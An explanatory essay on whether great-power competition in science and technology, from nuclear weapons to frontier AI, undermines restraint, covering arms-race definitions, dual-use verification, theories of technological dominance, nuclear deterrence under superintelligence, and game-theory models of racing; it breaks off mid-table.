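# Great-power competition in science and technology, and why it works against restraint

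## What a technology race is, and what restraint would mean

Great-power competition in science and technology is the effort of the world's strongest states to stay ahead of one another in research, industry and weapons. A great power usually means a state with interests across the globe and the military strength to defend them. Britain and Germany competed in this way before the First World War, the United States and the Soviet Union did so during the Cold War, and the United States and China do so now. Many scholars believe that such rivalry speeds up the development of dangerous technologies and keeps the rivals from agreeing to limit them.

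The *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* argues a broad version of this thesis, that strategic competition has "accelerated and even caused" the development and deployment of transformative technologies. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, published it jointly with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, to examine the philosopher William MacAskill's claim that most of the risk humanity faces comes from hot or cold wars between great powers. According to the report, competing governments race for military superiority, grow paranoid about their rivals' intentions and build secretive bureaucracies. It traces seven effects of this behaviour, in three groups: a higher risk of war, a higher risk of accidents, and the wider spread of dangerous technologies.

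Founders Pledge also admits to a lot of uncertainty about the size of these effects and, for some of them, about whether competition raises or lowers the danger. Competition could lower it because a state that makes its rival less secure may also deter that rival from attacking, as Scharre (2021) points out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Competition does not always speed up innovation, either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) cites economic research in which competition stimulates innovation under some conditions and weakens the incentive to innovate under others, a relation that economists draw as an upside-down U. Founders Pledge still expects fiercer competition to mean more risk for most of the seven effects. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect the same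 of AI, though they doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

The claim that great powers are racing and the claim that racing works against restraint need separate evidence. Rivals can race to build a technology and still sign a treaty on some part of it. Negotiations between states that have little fear of each other can also collapse over money or trade secrets.

### Technology races and arms races

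In a technology race, rivals each try to reach or field a technology first because they expect the leader to gain a lasting advantage. The *AI race* entry in the wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, describes the extreme form, a winner-take-all contest in which whoever develops the technology first gets all or most of the benefit.

The definition refers only to the advantage that rivals expect, because that advantage may never arrive. Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest over AI has no finish line comparable to the first Moon landing, and that breakthroughs leak so quickly that a leader who speeds up may speed up its competitors too. Even if they are right, two governments that believe otherwise will still hurry and take the risks that come with hurrying, so a race can exist without the expected advantage.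 Arbel and Tokson also warn that policymakers who treat AI development as a race may start one, because each side reads the other's investment as a threat.

An arms race is competitive and unusually fast growth in the weapons or military spending of rival states. Scharre takes the classic definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. It requires the military outlays of two or more states to grow at abnormal rates at the same time, because of their rivalry and not domestic causes. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race the rate exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. A budget that grows by 5 percent a year doubles in about fourteen years, while one that grows by 25 percent doubles in just over three. Other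 scholars set a different threshold or none, but most look for a rapid rise above the normal level. The standard examples are the Anglo-German contest in warships before 1914 and the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union.

In an arms race, states compete to have more weapons, while in a technology race they compete to develop or achieve something first. Two navies can run an arms race with ships that both already know how to build. States can also race to reach the Moon or build a new kind of computer without developing weapons or sharply raising defence spending. The two contests often overlap, and a race to invent a weapon may turn into a race to stockpile it.

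Most scholars avoid calling the competition over AI as a whole an arms race. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and found broad agreement on this point. The main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, whereas a warhead is a specific weapon. Scharre likens AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Many of the writers in the review therefore prefer broader terms such as "technology race". Their agreement is more telling because they find the nuclear comparison useful and might have been expected to use nuclear terms too. They accept that a technology race in AI could include an arms race in its military applications, but that narrower claim needs to be tested separately against military spending.

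Not everyone keeps to this usage. Project Ploughshares (2025), a Canadian peace research organisation, writes of a "growing arms race" in emerging military technologies. The choice of words matters in practice because "arms race" suggests a familiar remedy, a treaty that caps the number of missiles or ships, and it is far from obvious what a treaty would cap for a technology that also runs hospitals and banks. The phrase also helps people who want no limits at all. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American politicians use the image of an arms race with China as a central argument against regulating AI at home.

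### Restraint

Restraint means choosing not to develop, test or field a technology that a state could build, or choosing to do so more slowly or more safely. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) uses the word more narrowly, for withholding a technology indefinitely, and treats delay as a separate strategy. The wider sense is more useful for studying rivals, because a government that rejects a permanent ban may still agree to postpone a test or add a safeguard. In either sense the state must have had a choice, so a country that lacks the money or the physicists to build a bomb is not showing restraint by going without one.

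A state can limit what it builds, limit how fast it builds, or take precautions. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union limited what they built when they abandoned radiological weapons, the "death dust" that would have spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb, with some 670,000 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima, was also never built. A state might limit its speed by delaying a deployment until engineers understand the system better. A lock that prevents a warhead from detonating without a secret code is a precaution that reduces neither the number of warheads nor the pace of production. A government can accept one of these forms of restraint and refuse the others, for example by building at full speed while testing every component.

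Development is unconstrained when no effective limit remains on what is built, how fast it is built, or with what precautions. A safety rule that managers waive whenever a deadline approaches is not an effective limit.

Restraint is unilateral if one state holds back alone and coordinated if rivals hold back together. Both have a poor reputation, and Maas sets out the reasons before disputing them. Sceptics doubt that any state would give up a powerful technology alone, and argue that if one did, less scrupulous developers would take over the field. They also argue that a worldwide ban would be hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce when the technology is valuable, changes quickly and also has civilian uses.

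Maas thinks the sceptics overlook much of the history. States undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. The United States dropped Project Westford, a scheme to secure its radio communications with half a billion copper needles in orbit. Maas argues that people underestimate how often such restraint occurs because weapons that were never built are easily forgotten. People who do remember them tend to assume that they would never have worked, and that their sponsors would otherwise have raced to build them.

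This is a useful correction, but the list mixes different kinds of cases. It includes the flying shuttle, which weavers went without for five thousand years until 1733, the early electric car and the French hovertrain. These examples show that technologies do not arrive on a fixed timetable, but none involved a state giving up an advantage to an armed rival, so they offer little evidence about whether restraint can survive enmity. The nuclear and radiological cases are more directly relevant. Maas is also cautious about applying the record to AI. Past unilateral restraint was often easier because development was slow, with uncertain benefits and nothing profitable to sell along the way, because a single institution owned the project, or because the public was averse to the technology. These conditions are weak or absent in AI.

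### Dual use and verification

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost every technology fits this definition to some degree. War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A government that wants to stop the production of biological agents will still want to allow brewing.

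Vaynman and Volpe argue that dual use complicates an agreement because it affects what each party can find out about the other. They ask how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. If the two uses look alike, the parties need much closer monitoring to detect a violation. But close monitoring exposes a great deal that has nothing to do with weapons if the technology is part of ordinary industry. Inspectors who visit a fermenter, for example, may also see a company's trade secrets.

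The problem has become harder on both counts since the Cold War, judging by the contrast Glaser (2025) draws in lecture slides for the Princeton School on Science and Global Security. Nuclear and space technologies were often bulky, governments funded and controlled them, and the military versions tended to have distinct features. Much of today's dual-use technology is deeply integrated into society and funded by private companies, and its civilian and military versions can be identical.

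Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, cites a UN expert panel that described it as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. Verification is meant to detect cheating, deter it, and build confidence among those who comply. Ticket inspection on a train does all three. It catches some passengers without tickets, persuades others to buy one, and shows those who paid that they are not the only ones. UNIDIR notes that the need for verification falls as trust rises. This is a problem for great powers, because the states that most need to inspect each other also have the most reason to keep inspectors out.

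### What would count as evidence

Seven cases test the thesis: the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, nuclear missiles and missile defence, biological weapons after the 1972 ban, advanced computer chips, frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and military AI. The same four questions apply to each: what leaders believed about the rival, what the rival was doing, what restraint anyone proposed, and whether competition or something else decided the outcome.

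Whether leaders believe they are in a race is a separate question from whether they are in one. Leaders act on what they believe, sometimes on weak intelligence, so a state can race hard against a rival that is barely competing. It also matters whether anyone proposed a limit, because competition cannot have defeated a limit that nobody proposed, although it may have discouraged people from proposing one.

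Deciding what caused the outcome is harder. To tell whether rivalry led a state to build a dangerous weapon, one has to ask whether the state would have built it without the rival, as quickly and with the same precautions. The V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors, is a difficult case. Scharre reports that the programme, under schedule pressure, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition, and that condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. Skipping tests is the kind of corner-cutting the thesis predicts, but the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, which can create such pressure even without a foreign rival.

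For AI, the alternative explanation is profit. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* describes innovation and production in the field as driven by profit motives, and if profit is the only cause, much of the technology would arrive without any contest between Washington and Beijing. Profit may not be the only cause, though. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) cites a study of six general-purpose technologies that needed large, long-term government investment to speed up their commercial development. Where fear of a rival persuaded a government to pay, the rivalry is partly responsible for the technology, even if private firms finished the work. Causation can also run the other way. Project Ploughshares treats great-power competition as both a cause and a consequence of new military technologies. To the extent that new weapons create rivalries, counting the weapons that appeared during rivalries will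 exaggerate rivalry's effect.

No one can rerun history without the rival to test the thesis directly. Hatz lists this among the recognised weaknesses of reasoning from precedent, along with reliance on single cases and biases in the surviving record. Indirect evidence is still possible. If a programme continues unchanged after its leaders learn that the rival has fallen far behind, something other than the rival is probably sustaining it by then. The thesis gains support if leaders start a programme, speed it up or drop a safeguard soon after news of the rival's progress, and give that news as their reason in private as well as in public.

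Cases of restraint need the same care. A state that gives up a weapon because it costs too much or does not work has not shown that rivals can hold back. A case counts against the thesis only if a state gave up something workable that a rival might still have wanted. Maas warns that the real reasons are often hard to establish, and that political infighting or diplomatic haggling sometimes explains what later looks like prudence. But Maas also finds a few cases in which concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure seems to have been decisive.

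## The argument that scientific leadership decides which state dominates

The expectation of a lasting advantage drives technology races. It rests on an argument that officials and scholars have made in several forms since 1945. The argument assumes that a state ahead in science and technology will have better weapons or a stronger economy than its rivals, that rivals cannot copy its advances fast enough to close the gap, and that a wide enough gap lets the leader impose its will on all other states. If all three assumptions hold, the leader will dominate, and a state that does not want to be dominated must lead or stop its rival from leading.

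The oldest version of the argument is about weapons. Another is about the industries that make a country rich. The newest is about a technology that might speed up its own improvement, which could let a small lead grow until nobody can catch up.

### What governments say

Xi Jinping told the Chinese Communist Party's congress in October 2022 that a new scientific and technological revolution was under way and that the international balance of power was shifting. He described the change as a source of "new strategic opportunities" for China, in a passage quoted in *The Determining Elements of the New Great Power Competition* (Medzini, 2024). In a 2018 speech to Chinese scientists, Xi had warned that China could not get key technologies by asking for them, buying them or begging for them.

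American governments have used similar language. The Trump administration wrote in its October 2020 strategy for critical and emerging technologies that "American dominance in science and technology is more important now than ever" and named 20 technologies to promote and protect. The Biden administration revised the list and in 2022 set out to keep the largest possible lead in advanced computer chips.

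Medzini finds that the United States treats technological leadership mainly as a matter of national security, while China's published plans present it as a path to global economic leadership and leave out military applications. The omission is weak evidence of what China's leaders want, because a government can plan for military uses without publishing the plan.

In his *Foreign Affairs* article *The Tech High Ground*, Jake Sullivan (2026), the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, calls technology "the central front in U.S.-Chinese competition" but rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. According to Sullivan, Americans concentrated on breakthroughs and trusted that economic and military power would follow, while China concentrated on production and on controlling things that other countries cannot do without, such as processed rare earths and batteries.

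These statements show that leaders in both countries connect technology with national power, but not that the state that leads in technology can dominate a rival. Officials who write strategies also compete for budgets, which gives them a reason to describe the stakes as high.

### Better weapons

The military version of the argument owes much to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the American government's wartime research office. In July 1945 Bush sent President Truman a report called *Science, the Endless Frontier*. Radar and other inventions had helped the Allies defeat Germany's submarines, but by a margin Bush considered dangerously small. Because new weapons depended on new scientific knowledge, he wanted the government to fund basic research in peacetime as well as in war. Later strategists went further than Bush, who argued that scientific progress was necessary for a country's security,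 not that it was enough to dominate others.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had the larger army in Europe, and American planners tried to offset its numbers with better technology. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration relied on nuclear weapons. In the 1970s, after the Soviet nuclear arsenal had caught up, the Pentagon turned to guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors. These became known as the first and second "offset" strategies. In 2014 the Pentagon announced a third, which focused on robotics and autonomous systems.

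The 1991 Gulf War is the usual evidence that such strategies work. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, puts the technological lead in that war at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that the technology was so devastating partly because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, in which case the same weapons would achieve less against a skilled army. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

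Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become harder for rivals to copy. They compare two attempts a century apart. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany was building comparable ships by the following year. China spent decades trying to match the American F-22 fighter, with the help of cyber espionage, but by their account still fell short, above all in engines. They attribute the difference to the growing complexity of weapons. Blueprints alone are of limited use for building a modern fighter, because so many parts must work together and much of the necessary knowledge lies in engineers' experience and their firms' routines.

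This is good evidence that a lead in a complex machine can last for many years, but it is less clear that a lead in software can. A spy who steals the plans for a jet engine still has to learn how to build it, whereas the stolen weights of an AI model (the numbers it learned in training) are a working copy. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to race and win, thinks China could steal such weights unless American laboratories greatly improve their security.

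A state must also know how to use the weapons it owns. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far armed forces must reorganise to use it. Expensive weapons that fit existing habits tend to favour states that are already rich and powerful. Innovations that demand new ways of organising can put those states at a disadvantage, because their successful armed forces have the most to unlearn. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the United States and Japan used it most effectively in the Second World War. More recently, Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones it had not invented.

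### Leading industries and the spread of technology

The economic version of the argument starts from uneven growth among states. Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that this unevenness, much of it due to technology, gradually shifts power from one state to another until the rising state tries to change the international order, often by war. George Modelski and William Thompson gave innovation a larger role in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), which linked the rise of each world power to bursts of innovation in a few fast-growing industries, in waves of roughly half a century.

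The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, sums up this tradition by saying that a great power becomes dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". The state that pioneers an industry earns unusually high profits until others learn to compete, and it can spend them on its armed forces and on the next generation of technology. Gilpin expected the leader to lose this advantage as technology spreads abroad and other states catch up.

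Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) offers a different explanation, which focuses on general-purpose technologies such as electricity. In the leading-sector theory, the gains come early, are concentrated in a few industries, and go to the country that innovates first. Ding expects the gains to come late, often after decades, and to go to the country that spreads the technology most widely. The book tests both theories on three industrial revolutions.

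| Period | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Britain leads because it dominates textiles and steam engines | Britain leads because it mechanises many industries | Britain led |
| Second Industrial Revolution | Germany's strength in chemicals should carry it to the front | The United States leads because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through its factories | The United States overtook Britain |
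| Third Industrial Revolution | Japan's strength in electronics should carry it past the United States | The United States stays ahead because computers spread more widely there | Japan did not overtake the United States |

Both theories predict British success in the first period, so only the timing and breadth of growth can distinguish them in that case. Germany and Japan are better tests, because each excelled in industries that were supposed to determine economic leadership, yet neither became the leading economy.

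Ding attributes much of the difference to education. Chemistry needed a few brilliant researchers, and Germany had them. Spreading a general-purpose technology takes many competent engineers who can adapt it to ordinary businesses. Mechanics' institutes trained such people through evening lectures during the First Industrial Revolution, and computer science degrees did so in the third.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a set of reviews with a reply by Ding. The reviewers accept that earlier scholars paid too little attention to diffusion, but they raise several problems. David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because its population was far too small. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since its economy reached 71 percent the size of the American one in the early 1990s, compared with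 around 65 percent for China today. This shows that Japan was a serious rival, but it doesn't fully answer Kang. With about half the population, Japan would have needed twice the American output per person to draw level. Its failure to do so is therefore weaker evidence about diffusion than the table suggests.

Drezner objects that governments cannot easily tell which technologies are general-purpose until long afterwards. Ding points to research that tries to identify them early by counting how many different kinds of patents refer to a technology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that Ding infers good institutions partly from the fact that diffusion happened, and that a country that excels at adopting technology need not become a dominant power. So even if Ding is right about growth, the claim that growth leads to domination needs a separate argument.

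Ding's account has nevertheless influenced people who want the United States to compete. Sullivan cites it and says that the Soviet Union lost the technological contest of the Cold War because it failed to spread inventions through its economy. Sullivan also argues that production matters for invention, because engineers who no longer make things gradually lose the knowledge they need to improve them. This partly restores the case for the leading-sector view, since a country that dominates manufacturing in one industry may go on to lead its research, as Sullivan believes has happened with Chinese batteries.

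A lead can also last because other countries get used to the leader's products. Mazarr, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, argues in *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership* (2026) that a nation whose inventions become the global standard gains influence over whatever comes next. But Mazarr also thinks, based on history, that a nation has little hope of dominating any particular field indefinitely. Once a technology is mature and widely available, a large and capable latecomer with efficient factories can take the market from its pioneers.

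How much a country risks by showing restraint depends on which theory is right. If the first country to invent something takes most of the gains, even a short delay could forfeit them. If the gains depend on adoption over several decades, a government can postpone a dangerous technology for six months without losing much. It may still resist safety rules that slow adoption at home, so Ding's theory weakens the case for rushing research more than the case for rushing adoption.

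### A lead that feeds itself

The third version of the argument is that AI will not follow the slow pattern of electricity or computers. In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. An AI that could do AI research might build a better successor, which would build a better one still. Bostrom thought the outcome would depend on how fast this happened. If it took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before anyone else had started, but if it took many years, several projects could advance side by side.

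Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to provide the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night. He argues that this could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that a lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq. *The Free World Must Prevail* adds that a few months might be enough if progress were faster still. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that, past some point, the leader could maintain or even widen its lead indefinitely.

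Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang explain in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) why this prospect would alarm even a government with no wish to dominate anyone. States cannot count on others for protection, so they try to preserve their power relative to their rivals. A technology that might replace human labour and transform warfare threatens that balance even if a rival has no hostile plans.

Recent AI development shows little sign of a lasting lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion. These advantages did not produce a lasting gap in capabilities, largely because developers learned to do more with less computing power. Believers in a decisive advantage can answer that they expect it only once AI does most of the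 research itself. A narrow gap before then does not settle whether they are right.

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. That forecast concerns research, but weapons also require factories, raw materials and trained crews. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds two conditions: a single state would have to develop superintelligence without interference from its rivals, and the result would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

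### Whether superintelligence could cancel nuclear deterrence

James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that this last condition can be met. Fearon's essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, starts from the fact that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945 a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and it has kept them despite the far larger American arsenal.

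Fearon compares older conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger party tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. If so, neither better conventional weapons nor a larger economy is enough to conquer a nuclear-armed state, however the leading state acquired them. The researcher Sam Winter-Levy makes the same point about AI in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, arguing that while nuclear deterrence lasts, a lead in AI will not necessarily let one state completely dominate another.

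To escape the threat of retaliation, a state would need either to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. If it depended on a thousand independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them would succeed would be about 37 percent. The real calculation would be harder, because nobody could test the whole attack in advance. Fearon does not see how even a superintelligent system could produce a reliable estimate of success.

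The defender could also respond by using decoys, choosing movements at random, or cutting its command systems off from outside networks. It could hide submarines in large lakes, beyond the reach of enemy vessels. Even perfect missile defence would leave other means of delivery, such as nuclear torpedoes or small bombs smuggled in along drug-trafficking routes. Fearon allows that AI capable of controlling people's minds could defeat these measures, but he considers such AI fanciful and notes that a state facing it would have more serious problems than the vulnerability of its missiles.

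Aschenbrenner's essay, written a year earlier, reaches the opposite conclusion. He imagines better sensors that find even the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If he were right, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the first state to develop such AI could become the only one with usable nuclear weapons and could dictate terms to everyone else.

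Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives a more careful version of this reply. Pimpale argues that a successful first strike has always been physically possible but much too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. AI might reverse this by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork that makes military hardware expensive. If interceptors cost $100,000 each, missile defence would be cheaper than attack. A state with a large AI lead could then build huge satellite networks to track submarines and mobile launchers, and put tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

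The cost reduction Pimpale expects is smaller than the argument requires. Pimpale expects AI to cut costs by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor in the example down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Getting it to $100,000 would take a factor of a hundred. Even a tenfold reduction would be hard to achieve. In the accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale cites, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper production and components. Pimpale thinks this is possible, and gives the example of instruments that sell for over $100,000 but contain perhaps a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

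A stronger objection to Fearon's reliance on countermeasures is that they may come too late. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that states generally take a very long time to modify their strategic defences. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that nuclear weapons would only buy time for a state without comparable AI, because it could not keep reinforcing its deterrent fast enough. But the leader faces delays too. A state cannot launch tens of thousands of interceptors overnight or in secret, and smuggling a bomb takes far less industry than building a shield in space. Fearon's argument is stronger as long as the laggard notices the threat and has a few years to respond. A sudden leap in AI, followed by equally sudden leaps in manufacturing, would favour the objection.

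Fear of losing the deterrent could be dangerous even if Fearon is right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the mere impression that an enemy can locate nuclear forces could undermine deterrence. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, also stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology.

### How large and lasting the lead must be

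A lead is useful only if it lasts longer than the leader needs to turn an invention into working forces. If rivals catch up in two years and deployment takes five, the inventor gains little. A research lead measured in months between AI models is therefore a poor indicator of military power by itself.

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War shows how much depends on the speed of progress. At the historical pace, a decisive lead over Iraq took 20 to 30 years. If a century of progress fits into ten years, the same lead would take two to three years. A three-month lead would then equal only two and a half years of ordinary progress. For it to equal 20 years, military technology would have to advance 80 times faster than normal. Factories and armed forces would also have to keep up, and Fearon and Horowitz both give reasons to think they would lag behind research.

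The lead a state needs also depends on its rival. A lead like the one in 1991 may be enough to defeat a state without nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear power, the leader would need a system that could disarm its rival. The leader would have to stay ahead while building that system, outpace every countermeasure, and be almost certain that the system would work the first time. Economic leadership requires a lead that lasts for decades and extends well beyond the industry in which it began.

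Falling far behind is still risky, because a laggard could lose a conventional war or depend on its rival for essential goods. Mazarr therefore proposes that the United States should prevent any major rival from gaining a lasting, dominant advantage in a critical field, and says that this does not require American dominance in any such field. Staying close to the frontier is easier than reaching it first, and a state can do so while delaying a dangerous technology, provided that its rival could not turn the delay into a usable advantage before the state caught up.

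## Why competing states find it hard to hold back together

A state that wants only to keep up with its rivals can still frighten them. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself also threaten other states, whereas a householder who puts bars on the windows endangers nobody. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut any rival off from its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain saw it as a threat and overlooked the threat its own fleet already posed to German trade.

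In a security dilemma, what one state does to be safer makes its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind, even if neither is aggressive. No higher authority can enforce promises between them, and today's leaders cannot bind their successors, so each state must consider how a rival that is peaceful now might later use the forces it is building.

The dilemma is worst for states that would lose a great deal if they held back and their rival did not. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, because it was an island with stable politics. Austria had strong powers on its borders and might have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. Leaders who think that the first state to develop a technology will dominate see themselves in Austria's position. According to Jervis, the dilemma eases when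 defence is easier than attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Before anyone has fielded a new weapon, it is often unclear whether either condition holds.

### Two games that look alike

Game theorists describe the problem with two simple games. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses a single model that can produce either game. In the model, two countries are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country either holds back to a normal pace or accelerates by putting less effort into safety.

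The first country to succeed receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both move at the same pace, they have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country wins with probability x, less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents the added danger of a catastrophe.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. Two countries that both hold back can each expect 6, the average of 10 and 2. A country that accelerates alone can expect 8 minus the cost. If the shared cost is 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the country's own payoff first and its rival's second.

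| Shared cost of 1 | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| State accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Competing states face a prisoner's dilemma. By accelerating, a state gets 7 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival accelerates. Both states therefore accelerate and end up with 5 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. A shared loss of 3 changes these payoffs.

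| Shared cost of 3 | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| State accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now the state prefers to hold back if its rival does. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can trap a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but one who runs off after a rabbit leaves the others with nothing. Both states prefer joint restraint to any other outcome, but fear can still prevent it, because a state that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, to get 3 instead of 1.

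The game changes from one type to the other when the shared harm exceeds what a state gains by accelerating alone, which is (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 2 in this example. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is greater than this gain divided by the harm. The chance must exceed two in three when the harm is 3, but only one in five when it is 10. A grave shared danger therefore helps cooperation, provided that both governments recognise it and each knows that the other does. A government that takes the danger seriously but thinks its rival dismisses it will still accelerate.

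Repeated contests usually make cooperation easier, because each side can punish cheating in the next round. A race to AGI ends when someone wins, so Abraham and colleagues also model a contest that may end in any round. Cooperation is easier to sustain in that model if the finish is probably far off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. As the finish approaches, the threat of later punishment weakens. In a newer RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic. He starts from a game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and finds that powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make matters worse. But a growing risk of shared catastrophe could still create conditions for cooperation.

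### How much safety racers give up

A model in which racers choose only between two speeds leaves out how many precautions each one skips. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each of n teams choose a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its technology then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. They had AI in mind, but the model fits other races with a large prize for finishing first.

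A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. If µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions. If µ is small, even a weak team may win by skipping them.

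The result depends on what the teams know. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all choose the same level of safety, s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds danger. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en).

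If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1. Weak teams take more risk because they are unlikely to win otherwise. The strongest team still wins, so the danger comes from races in which even the strongest team is weak.

If everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the best two teams matters. To overtake the leader, the runner-up has to cut its safety below the leader's by more than the gap. If it lets the leader win instead, the outcome is worth s(1 − e) to it, where s is the leader's safety level. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the runner-up to overtake.

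Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the chance of disaster.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
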